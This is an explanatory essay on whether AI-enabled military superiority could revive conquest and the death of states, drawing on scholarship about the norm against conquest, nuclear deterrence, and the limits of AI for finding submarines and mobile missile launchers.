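# Could AI-enabled military superiority bring back the conquest and elimination of states?

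## What does it mean for a state to die, and what would make conquest pay?

Conquest is taking territory by force with the intention of keeping it. For most of history it was an ordinary part of relations between states, and sometimes the losing state ceased to exist. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea early in the twentieth century. Since 1945 states have kept fighting over land, but hardly any have disappeared by force.

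Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could end that lull by letting a state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, making it cheap to hold down a hostile population, or giving one country a lead that no other could resist. Others expect nuclear weapons, defenders' firepower and ordinary politics to keep borders roughly where they are. They disagree partly about definitions, since "conquest" can mean anything from the seizure of an islet to the end of a country, and partly about what a conqueror would gain and lose.

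### What counts as the death of a state

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal supplied the definition of state death that most later work uses or disputes. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) describes it as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. A country that can no longer make its own treaties, alliances or wars has stopped being a separate actor, even if its language, courts and town councils survive. State death is violent when force causes it.

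To count deaths one also has to say what was alive. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, made the first systematic study of how often states die and why. According to Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on that article, Fazal took the list of states from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic database. It admits only countries with at least 500,000 people and some form of diplomatic recognition. The notes give four ways for such a state to die: conquest, prolonged occupation, merger into a federation, and dissolution. (Dissolution fits the definition loosely. Czechoslovakia lost its foreign policy to two successors, not to a neighbour.)

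A state can lose a province and survive. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost land and people, but the government in Kyiv still ran the country's foreign policy. Seizing part of a state is now much more common than seizing all of it. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) compiled new data on conquest attempts and found that attempts to take part of a state remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised, while attempts to take whole states did not. Challengers now tend to seize a small area, often one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war over it. Conquest could therefore become much more frequent without any state dying.

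A change of regime is harder to classify. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and put a friendlier government in Budapest, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978. Neither absorbed the country, and Fazal treats both as interference that left the state in existence. A more recent case is the American raid of 3 January 2026 that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *What Trump's Intervention in Venezuela reveals about International Law* (Hofer, 2026) places the raid in a long American pursuit of regime change there. By Fazal's test, such a raid does not kill the state so long as a government in Caracas keeps formal charge of its foreign policy. Anyone who cares about real independence may find this test too generous, since Hungary after 1956 kept formal charge of its foreign policy but was not free to leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The test also doesn't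 count control through an obedient local government as state death. This matters for later arguments about AI, because a conqueror who can run a country that way has little reason to annex it.

Some states also end by consent. East and West Germany united, as did North and South Yemen, and the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up. In *what's the difference?* (2022), a blog excerpt from a news article on the decline of conquest, Fazal says such unions and break-ups have recently been "far outpacing" violent state deaths.

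### How many states have died

Half the countries on an 1816 map of the world no longer exist, according to Fazal's *State Death*. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently.

According to Knowt's notes on the 2004 article, 50 of 202 states have died since 1816, 35 of them violently. The share of states that died violently is therefore about 17 per cent, compared with a quarter for the years before 1945. Much of the difference arises because the 202 include the many countries that gained independence after the Second World War, very few of which have died.

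In Fazal's statistical model, a state's risk of violent death in any given year after 1945 was about 6% of the earlier risk, controlling for its power, its alliances and whether it lay between two rivals. Fazal writes that violent state death "virtually ceases". So few states died violently after 1945 that the exact ratio depends on how a handful of cases are classified, but no plausible reclassification would return the risk to its earlier level.

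Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, uses a wider definition, counting as a state any set of state-like bodies that controls a populated territory, with or without diplomatic recognition. Somaliland therefore qualifies, and Somalia's collapse in 1991 counts as a death, although no other country took over its foreign policy. In a chapter of the same book, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke reports that the decline after 1945 disappears for recognised states when the developed world is excluded. Fazal's definition suits a question about conquest better because it requires a conqueror, but Lemke's result suggests that the decline may owe much to events in Europe.

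Occupation, meaning military control of another country's territory and people, still happens. *Concluding Conquest*, a study of why occupiers leave, counts 42 occupations begun since the Second World War, 13 of them ongoing when the study was written.

### The disputed cases since 1945

North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 is the strongest candidate for an old-fashioned violent state death. South Vietnam's government had its own army and embassies, and it permanently lost both to an invader. But the two Vietnams may not have been separate states to begin with. UCDP's *Government of South Vietnam*, an entry in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's record of organised violence, traces the country to a 1954 partition that was meant to be temporary under that year's peace accords. The Center for Systemic Peace, which also tracks conflicts, accordingly lists Vietnam as a reunification,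 alongside Germany and Yemen. Fazal's definition depends on who controlled foreign policy before and after, and by that test South Vietnam died.

Iraq had a plainer motive for invading Kuwait in 1990. Kuwait had lent Iraq money during the Iran-Iraq War, and according to UCDP, Iraq wanted Kuwait to cancel the debt and pay compensation for exceeding its oil quota. When Kuwait refused to meet all of these demands, Iraq invaded and tried to annex it. An American-led coalition reversed the annexation within seven months. Whether Kuwait died as a state and was then restored depends on how long an occupation must last to count as state death.

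Afghanistan after 2001 and Iraq after 2003 raise the opposite problem, since the occupier never wanted the land. Fazal still counts both as violent state deaths because the United States toppled their governments and took control, even though it left the borders unchanged. Iraq is the clearer case because an American-led authority governed it outright for more than a year, whereas in Afghanistan an Afghan interim administration took office within weeks of the Taliban's fall.

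Lists of modern conquests often include other cases that do not belong in a count of dead states. The Economist (2022) cites India's absorption of Goa in 1961 and of Sikkim in 1975. Goa was a Portuguese possession. Sikkim had already left its foreign affairs to India, and it had well under half a million people. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine an "outlier" because it targeted an entire sovereign country, but Ukraine has survived. That leaves South Vietnam as the only case here in which one state absorbed another by force and kept it.

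### Deterrence, AGI and selection

A state deters an attack by convincing the attacker that the response would hurt it more than the attack could benefit it. Nuclear weapons help make that threat believable because a few warheads can destroy a few cities, but an attacker might hope to destroy the weapons first. Nuclear powers therefore seek a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. They hide missiles in submarines, move them around on trucks or bury them in hardened silos. A "splendid first strike" is strategists' term for an attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons before any can be used. It would have to be nearly perfect to be worth trying, since even a small surviving force could do terrible harm. Some nuclear powers also promise to defend their allies, so invading a country that has no nuclear weapons may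 still carry some nuclear risk.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people can, including planning a campaign, designing a missile, reading intercepted messages and running a ministry. People disagree about where the threshold lies. A narrower tool, such as software that picks out tanks in satellite pictures, does one job, whereas the owner of an AGI could set it to any of these jobs and get more of it by adding computers, without waiting for new staff to grow up and train. Many claims about AI and war do not depend on AGI, since a drone can steer itself into a trench without it, but the claim that one state could pull far ahead of all the others usually does.

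Selection among states is the process by which some kinds of state last and others vanish, so that the survivors' traits become common. If conquerors kept destroying countries with weak armies, then after a century most of the remaining countries would have strong ones, even if no government had planned it. Realist theories of international politics, which treat states as rivals with no authority above them, often rely on this mechanism, but the evidence for it is thin. Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival in the 2004 study; a state's location mattered more. Lemke studied a much larger population of states and found that strength was unrelated to death and that victory in conflict was not associated with longer survival. Conflict may still shape states in other ways. In a review of Lemke's book, Gleditsch mentions arguments that it often strengthens them. Selection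 is also partly undone when dead states return. Fazal estimates that about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back.

### A simple calculation

Whether conquest pays comes down to a comparison of gains and costs. The inequality below is a deliberate simplification, drawn up here to keep the arguments about AI apart, and it is not a model from the research literature. Conquest pays when

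**p(V − H) > W + qD + S**

The left side is the attacker's expected gain: the value of the prize minus the cost of holding it, all multiplied by the chance of winning. The right side is the attacker's total expected loss from the war, nuclear retaliation and punishment by other states. The units are arbitrary, with the prize set at 100.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Claims about AI that would change it |
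|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of winning | 0.8 | AI and drones favour the attacker (p rises) or the defender (p falls) |
| V | Value of the prize, beyond what trade would have brought | 100 | An economy run by AI needs captured workers less, and perhaps land, energy and minerals more |
| H | Cost of holding the prize | 60 | Automated surveillance and policing replace occupation troops (H falls) |
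| W | Cost of the war | 20 | Cheap autonomous weapons spare the attacker's soldiers (W falls) or help the defender kill more of them (W rises) |
| q | Chance of nuclear retaliation | 1% or 0.05% | AI finds the weapons before launch, or cyberattack blocks the order to fire (q falls) |
| D | Damage from retaliation | 10,000 | Missile defence stops some of the warheads (D falls) or all of them (q falls) |
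| S | Punishment by other states | 5 | A state far ahead in AI can ignore sanctions (S falls) |

With these numbers, the expected gain is 0.8 × (100 − 60), or 32. If the chance of nuclear retaliation is 1 per cent, the costs are 20 + 100 + 5 = 125, almost four times the gain. If the chance is 0.05 per cent, the costs are 20 + 5 + 5 = 30, and the attack is barely worthwhile. The break-even point is 0.07 per cent, or about one chance in 1,400.

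At a 1 per cent risk, the expected loss from retaliation alone equals the value of the whole prize. Suppose AI made victory certain, war and occupation involved no other losses or expense, and the rest of the world was indifferent. The attacker would still gain 100 and lose an expected 100, for a net gain of zero. In this example, then, better drones and cheaper policing cannot make conquering a nuclear-armed state worthwhile unless something also lowers q or D. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses, would be so dangerous because it could change nearly every term at once.

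The inequality leaves out a lot. Leaders act on their beliefs about p, q and H, which can be badly wrong. Fazal points out that invaders struggle to predict how hard a population will resist, as Vladimir Putin did in Ukraine. V is whatever the attacker cares about, which may have little to do with income: Putin was already saying in 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a state". The chance of retaliation also depends on the aim of the attack, since a government facing extinction has more reason to retaliate than one that has lost a strip of border. It is also doubtful that the destruction of one's own cities can be measured in the same units as a captured province. A cautious leader might refuse to attack even if the chance of retaliation were far below one in 1,400.

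For a target with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, q is zero, so the costs in the example drop to 25. Conquest pays, but the gain of 32 exceeds the costs by only 7. Raising the cost of holding the country from 60 to 70, or the punishment from 5 to 12, would eliminate that margin. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them have survived since 1945. For many of them, the prize must be worth less than in the example, or the war, occupation and punishment must cost more.

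## Why has conquest almost stopped killing states since 1945?

Several things changed at about the same time. In 1945 the United Nations (UN) Charter banned taking territory by force. The United States came out of the war as the strongest power, had little interest in gaining more land, and had built and used the first nuclear weapons. Over the next three decades nationalists won independence for most colonies, and growing trade let rich countries buy foreign oil and ore without ruling the places that produced them. Any comparison of the years before and after 1945, including Fazal's estimate of how far the risk of violent state death fell, reflects all of these changes together.

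Fazal mainly credits the norm against conquest, the shared rule since 1945 that states may not change borders by force, but accepts that nuclear weapons, the Cold War and trade contributed. Other scholars think the norm had little effect. These explanations predict different things about small islands, poor countries and states with nuclear weapons, so researchers can test them against each other.

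### The norm and its enforcement

A written rule against conquest existed well before conquest declined. The members of the League of Nations promised in 1919 to respect one another's territory, and governments renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. *Might Unmakes Right* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2025) treats the pact as the origin of the modern ban and the UN Charter as reinforcing that ban.

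Goettlich, in *Could conquest return?*, traces the norm against conquest to an older and more self-interested source, American trade policy. From 1899, under its Open Door policy, the United States pressed the other great powers to leave China intact and open to all merchants, because old-fashioned empires there might have shut out American business. When Japan conquered Manchuria, the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that his government would not recognise the result, and the League of Nations' council adopted the same position in February 1932. Goettlich argues that Britain's foreign secretary liked the idea because it spared him stronger measures such as sanctions. Non-recognition became international law but made little difference in Manchuria. Italy went on to conquer Ethiopia, and Japan invaded the rest of China.

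So the rule alone did not protect states. Fazal argues that the difference after 1945 was that the world's strongest state saw enforcing it as a way to keep the peace. Newly independent countries had their own reasons to write similar commitments into the charters of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. Many African borders cut across ethnic groups, and disputing one border might have led to disputes over the others.

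Kuwait is the main case of enforcement. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990 and announced a merger within a week. The UN Security Council demanded a withdrawal on the day of the invasion, imposed an embargo four days later, declared the annexation void, and in late November authorised force if Iraq had not left by 15 January. An American-led coalition started bombing within two days of that deadline and drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February. Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law* cites Kuwait as a country outside the American security umbrella that the United States protected anyway.

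The expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 is good evidence that a coalition can punish conquest. It is weaker evidence that the norm against conquest was the motive, because Kuwait had oil, neighbouring Saudi Arabia had much more, and an Iraqi army on the Saudi border would have alarmed Washington with or without a UN Charter. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, its former patron, voted for the use of force. Washington was more lenient when its friends took land. It tolerated Turkey's seizure of northern Cyprus in 1974, and in 2019 it became the first government to recognise Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967. New Lines Magazine reported that France objected to the recognition on the grounds that states have a duty not to recognise an illegal situation.

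Protection from conquest has also had a downside. Fazal points to Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to guard his borders. If the norm against conquest did help states like Mobutu's survive, they would be badly prepared for its disappearance.

### Small seizures and the fear of war

If governments held back because they thought it wrong to take land, they should have seized fewer small territories as well as fewer large ones, since the rule applies to both. Fear of war would instead have led them to give up only the seizures likely to start one.

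Altman's data on conquest attempts include attempts that failed and attempts that never led to a war, which a list of wars would omit. The latest version covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, or about five every three years, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*.

Small seizures of territory continued while large conquests became rarer, as the fear of war would predict. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. The usual approach now is the fait accompli, a quick grab that leaves the victim to choose between accepting a small loss and starting a war over it. Altman concludes that states have become wary of aggression that could cause a war, not of changing borders as such, and that conquest declined because war did. The standard case for the norm, which the political scientist Mark Zacher made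 in 2001, holds that war declined because conquest did. Altman reports that most of the evidence for it does not hold up in the new data.

A fait accompli can go wrong. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines, and Britain sent a fleet to retake the islands. The value of the land does not easily explain why anyone takes such risks. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that those who seize land often want "to be seen seizing it", and traces many attempts to officers pursuing their careers.

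Altman's findings could reflect a norm that outsiders enforce only against gross violations, because such a norm would also produce few large conquests and many small ones. The findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments now find taking land unthinkable. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, observes that other countries reacted weakly when Russia took Crimea in 2014 and much more strongly in 2022, when it tried to take all of Ukraine. An attacker who expects that pattern has a reason to keep its conquests small, even if it does not fear war itself.

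In *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, O'Mahoney (2024) argues that war itself lost its legitimacy, and that the decline of conquest is one of several consequences. Declarations of war and peace treaties have also become rarer, and other states often refuse to recognise the outcomes of wars as legal. A rule about territory doesn't obviously explain why governments declare war less often. O'Mahoney's account of what states avoid is close to Altman's, but the explanation of why they avoid it is closer to Fazal's.

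### Poor countries and the norm

Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* tests the norm on state survival instead of seizures. It also considers three ways the norm might have kept states alive: more trade, more international organisations, and superpower support for weak governments. In the developing world, deaths did not decline after 1945 among recognised states, but they did in Lemke's wider population, which includes unrecognised bodies such as Somaliland. The norm should have had the opposite effect, since it is supposed to govern relations between recognised states.

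One weakness in comparing the rates of state death before and after 1945 is that the developing world had few recognised states to provide an earlier baseline, because empires ruled most of Africa and much of Asia. Most of the countries that the norm against conquest is supposed to have saved became independent only after the norm was established.

The change is clear in Europe. Germany and the Soviet Union occupied or absorbed about a dozen European states between 1938 and 1941, and much of the post-war decline in conquest comes from that not happening again. A worldwide rule against conquest should have had a worldwide effect, whereas the two great Cold War alliances, and the nuclear weapons behind them, were concentrated in Europe.

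### Nuclear weapons and the auction of risk

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues for nuclear weapons as an explanation. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed the sequence of war as well as increasing its destructive power. Before them, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do as it liked with the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy those cities even while its own army is losing, so winning on the battlefield no longer makes the victor safe.

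Fearon compares older great-power wars to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. A serious crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by raising the risk of nuclear war. One side might move troops forward, and the other might put missiles on alert. In the extreme, a side can bid by using a few nuclear weapons. The side willing to tolerate more risk or damage tends to get its way. Since the side losing on the ground can always raise the bid, Fearon argues that the balance of interests matters at least as much as the balance of forces.

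A calculation, which is not Fearon's, shows how lopsided the auction can be. Suppose each side would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war, in the same arbitrary units as the inequality in the previous section. An attacker that values the prize at 100 should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1 per cent. A defending government that values its survival at 2,000 should accept up to 20 per cent. The attacker therefore drops out first, and doubling its army would not change either limit.

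Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it still could not invade safely, and it has not been able to force the Kim family to give up its nuclear weapons.

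Nuclear weapons alone don't explain North Korea's survival. The country first tested a nuclear device in 2006. By then it had survived for more than fifty years after the Korean War, with China as an ally and Seoul in range of its guns. Fearon himself notes how exposed the city is to a conventional barrage. Nuclear weapons may have made the regime much safer since then.

Nuclear deterrence also cannot directly account for the survival of countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. It may have helped some of them indirectly. Many of the states that Germany and the Soviet Union overran lay in the path of a war between great powers, and nuclear weapons give great powers a strong reason not to fight another one. This would explain both the decline of war that is central to Altman's account and the weaker protection of outlying territory. Argentina attacked the Falklands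 even though Britain had nuclear weapons, presumably because a British threat to destroy Buenos Aires over the islands would have been hard to believe.

### Nationalism and profit

Nationalism makes a conquered country harder to keep. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a dead state returns, and that few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims. The one lasting absorption of a state since 1945, North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam, fits this explanation quite well because the two populations mostly shared a nationality. But nationalism is better at explaining why conquerors leave than why states don't invade in the first place, since Germany and the Soviet Union invaded Poland in 1939 even though the Poles were fervent nationalists.

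The economic argument is that trade removed the need to conquer. The American sociologist William Graham Sumner made a version of this argument in the 1890s, claiming that a trade agreement with a "civilised" people would bring the benefits of ruling them. Two world wars followed, so the opportunity to trade was not enough on its own to stop governments from wanting territory.

### The norm in 2025 and 2026

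Fazal judges the strength of a norm by what other governments say and do when a state breaks it. By that measure, the norm against conquest has weakened since 2022. Europe kept up its sanctions on Russia, but many countries elsewhere maintained normal relations with Moscow, and by early 2025 American participation in the sanctions was in doubt. She does not think the norm has collapsed, because violators still make excuses. Putin says Ukraine is not a real state, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, denies any part in the M23 rebels' conquests in eastern Congo.

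She expects attempts to conquer whole countries to remain rare, at least for now, while small land grabs in places of unclear status become more common. One of her examples is Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, which drew very little response. This is a poor test of the norm, because the norm protects recognised borders and most governments already regarded the region as part of Azerbaijan.

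The change in American policy is better evidence. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States called on Russia to leave Crimea, citing "a bedrock international principle". Early in his second, Trump refused to rule out force to take Greenland or the Panama Canal, as the legal website Just Security noted. *A Concise History of Twenty Peace Offers by Ukraine* (Beefeater Fella, 2026), a partisan pro-Ukraine newsletter, reports that his envoy Steve Witkoff circulated terms in spring 2025 that included American legal recognition of Russian control of Crimea. *Trump, Putin and Xi meet without Ukraine in Shenzhen* (YAC News, 2026), also a weak source, describes an American draft that would recognise Russian control of Ukraine's east.

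Better-known outlets reported milder proposals in the autumn of 2026. An October outline included a demilitarised zone in the Donbas (Ukraine's eastern Donetsk and Luhansk regions), eased sanctions for Russia and European Union membership for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). In November, American negotiators suggested redrawing the borders of the two regions so that Russia could claim full control of both, according to Meduza's *US proposed Ukraine redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026). Ukraine rejected the idea. Talks had stalled over Moscow's demand for about 5,200 square kilometres that its army had failed to capture in almost five years of fighting, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026).

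Fazal thinks an unofficial partition of Ukraine would do less damage to the norm against conquest than a transfer of land that other governments recognise. Most of the world would still regard the land as Ukraine's, as it regards Abkhazia and South Ossetia as Georgia's. If governments recognised the transfer with American approval, a historical guardian of the norm would have endorsed a conquest. A serious counterargument comes from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, whom Goettlich cites. About four centuries ago, Grotius held that states should honour even unjust peace treaties, because some wars cannot end without them. A settlement that gave Russia legal title would revive that older law. It might save many lives in Ukraine, but other governments would learn that a conqueror who holds out for long enough can obtain legal title.

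Greenland shows how much a powerful state can seek without annexing territory. *Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) recounts Trump's months of threats to annex the island. On 22 September 2026, he signed a security agreement with the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers that lets the United States expand its base at Pituffik and set up two more defence areas. Trump had described the deal as "permanent control over security, and all other needs", but *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (The Dispute Index, 2026) points out that the text reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenland's right to self-determination. When Trump told reporters in late November that "we got Greenland", a Danish official replied that "Trump hasn't got Greenland" (Percival, *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim*, 2026).

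Formally, the border did not change. But the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use, and in this case threats came before a concession. It is unclear how far the threats caused the concession, because the United States already had military rights in Greenland under a 1951 agreement and might have obtained more by asking.

### What better weapons would change

AI would affect states differently because different restraints protect them from conquest. North Korea relies heavily on its ability to retaliate. Botswana has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, so its safety must come from its neighbours having little reason to want it, their fear of a costly war, the norm against conquest, or the prospect of ruling people who would resist. A system that could find every hidden missile would gravely endanger North Korea's government but make little direct difference to Botswana.

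Against a nuclear power, such a system would take away the weaker side's ability to escalate toward nuclear war, so military strength would again decide the conflict rather than willingness to risk a nuclear exchange. Fearon doubts that even AGI would let an attacker do this with any confidence against a state that had prepared its forces well.

Cheap autonomous weapons could make conquest more likely without affecting nuclear deterrence. If Altman is right that states mainly avoid seizures that might lead to war, anything that makes war shorter and cheaper for the attacker weakens that restraint. Such weapons could also let attackers use the fait accompli against larger targets. The method now works best on unguarded places, but an attacker that could disable a small country's defences and occupy its capital within hours might try it on a whole state. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days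 in 1990 without AI, and lost it because a much stronger coalition was willing to fight.

If the norm and nationalism have been the more important restraints, better weapons are less of a threat, and American diplomacy over Ukraine may matter more than drones. Weapons don't oblige other governments to recognise an annexation or make a population welcome foreign rule. But enforcement depends on military strength. A country that led in AI and still wanted to defend borders could reverse an annexation by a weaker state more easily than the coalition did in 1991. If the leading country were itself the conqueror, others might only be able to refuse to recognise the result, as the League did over Manchuria.

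## Could AI find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons protect a state from invasion only while it can still use them after an attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to take that ability away. An attacker could destroy every weapon in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. The main difficulty in a splendid first strike is finding the weapons, and AI is good at searching through large amounts of data.

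Lalwani and Winter-Levy still doubt that AI will make such a strike possible against a major nuclear power. Lieber and Press (2017), two American political scientists, argue that the computer revolution has greatly improved the attacker's position by undermining both traditional ways of protecting nuclear weapons. Accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos, and better sensors can find hidden weapons. Their argument is much stronger for silos than for submarines.

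### Submarines

Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so navies look for submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 two missile submarines, Britain's HMS Vanguard and France's Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) cites the accident to show how hard it is for nuclear submarines to detect one another. He expects the American, Russian and Chinese fleets to remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years.

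Sonar that only listens does not reveal the searcher's position, but its range is short. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick quotes estimated the range of American sonar in the Miyako Strait, a passage from the East China Sea to the Pacific. A line of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a large array on the seabed would detect one at 5 to 63 kilometres. Even after detecting a submarine, the best seabed arrays could place it only within a radius of about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026), a European military research body. Aircraft would then have to search an area roughly the size of Belgium.

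AI can help pick out a submarine's faint sound from background noise, but false alarms limit how much it helps. Suppose a system judges a million sounds an hour and wrongly identifies one in every 10,000 as a submarine. It will raise 100 false alarms an hour. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more real submarines. Better software improves this trade-off without removing it, and Stefanick notes that published neural networks still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies that analysts most often expect to expose submarines and concluded that only AI applied to listening sonar would improve detection. Sanchez calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

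Other sensors avoid the noise but have different weaknesses:

- **Magnetic detectors** notice the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, at a range of about one kilometre. The disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so reaching the six kilometres that some people claim for quantum sensors would take 6³, or 216, times the sensitivity. Stefanick adds that decoys would easily fool such a sensitive instrument.
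- **Radar satellites** can sometimes see the pattern that a submarine's wake makes on the surface. This works best when the submarine is shallow and fast, and missile submarines on patrol stay deep and slow.
- **Lasers** reach some way into the water, but not through cloud, which covers between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

Sanchez's *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, from an earlier seminar, judged that detecting ballistic missile submarines from space would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Someone who expects AI to compress decades of research into a few years will give that judgement less weight, although faster research would not change the opacity of seawater.

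Underwater drones might get around the search problem by following each submarine continuously. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, warns American policymakers to prepare for a time when such vessels make the fleet vulnerable. Stefanick calculates how many drones this would take in the open ocean. Because drones run out of energy, each would have to hand the trail to another, and it would have to call for that help quietly. Even with a generous communication range of 10 kilometres, the attacker would need a drone every 10 kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take 100,000 drones on station, with many more in transit or under repair. Longer-lasting batteries would not reduce the number on station, because it depends on how far the drones can communicate without being heard. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear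 Deterrence* argues that expense, rather than physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach, and a drone fleet of this size is an example. Even if automated factories made the drones cheap, the victim could still see the fleet coming and jam, deceive or destroy it.

Russia and China keep their missile submarines closer to home, in defended waters that strategists call bastions, each covering about 3 million square kilometres. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines in one of them. The assumptions favour the hunters. They already know which fifth of the bastion each target is in, they detect everything within 10 kilometres, they have no false alarms, and nobody hunts them. At 10 kilometres an hour, a pair of them would take about 63 days to cover its share once. A moving target can slip into water they have already searched, so the chance of having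 found it after *t* days is roughly

**1 − e^(−t/63)**

After 180 days the hunters have about a 95 per cent chance of having found any given submarine and a 77 per cent chance of having found all five. After 60 days the chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent. If AI doubled the detection range, the hunters would reach the 180-day odds in 90 days. The calculation leaves out the need to keep following the first submarine until they have found the last.

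It is easier to follow a submarine from the day it leaves port, and the United States once did this well. Winter-Levy describes research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on periods between the 1960s and the 1980s when the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realise. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to reach the open ocean through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy says that even this advantage never amounted to a splendid first strike. The Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines and kept more of them in bastions. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage in quietness and hearing it had over the Soviet navy. It also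 has fewer attack submarines to hunt with in the Atlantic and Pacific, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Still, the episode shows that a fleet can be much easier to find than outsiders believe.

New sensors can also protect a country's own submarines. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer Chinese network, stretching from the seabed to space, and present it as a threat to American submarines. By Stefanick's reasoning, such a network is most useful near home, where China can repair it, defend it and use it to catch American submarines that enter the bastions. The defender also gets better data for training AI, because it can record its own waters all year. Fairly simple decoys can also help protect submarines. A Russian design bureau advertises an underwater drone called Surrogat, with a range of about 1,400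 kilometres, that can imitate a submarine. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow.

### Road-mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which move around and hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. AI is likely to help more in finding these trucks than in searching at sea. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals probably already supply more data than human analysts can review, and public parades have provided plenty of pictures for training software to recognize the trucks.

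The attacker doesn't need a launcher's exact position, because it can bombard the whole area the launcher could have reached since someone last saw it. If the launcher drives at speed *v*, time *t* passes between the last sighting and the explosion, and one warhead destroys any launcher within distance *r*, the attack needs roughly

**(vt ÷ r)²**

warheads. Take a speed of 40 kilometres an hour and a destructive radius of 5 kilometres, both chosen for illustration. If analysis takes half an hour and the missile's flight another half hour, the attacker needs 64 warheads per launcher, or 6,400 for a force of 100, which is more than the United States has. Suppose AI makes the analysis instantaneous. The attacker then needs 16 per launcher, or 1,600 in all. If it also fires from a nearby submarine, so that only 15 minutes pass in total, it needs 4 per launcher and 400 in all. Roads and terrain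 would reduce these numbers by limiting where a heavy truck can go.

The same formula shows why simple countermeasures work. If a launcher drives twice as fast or stays out of sight for twice as long, the attacker needs four times as many warheads to destroy it. Adding nine decoys that the attacker can't tell from the real launcher multiplies the number by ten. Winter-Levy stresses that a state can do all of this without advanced AI, although faster driving makes an accident with a nuclear missile more likely.

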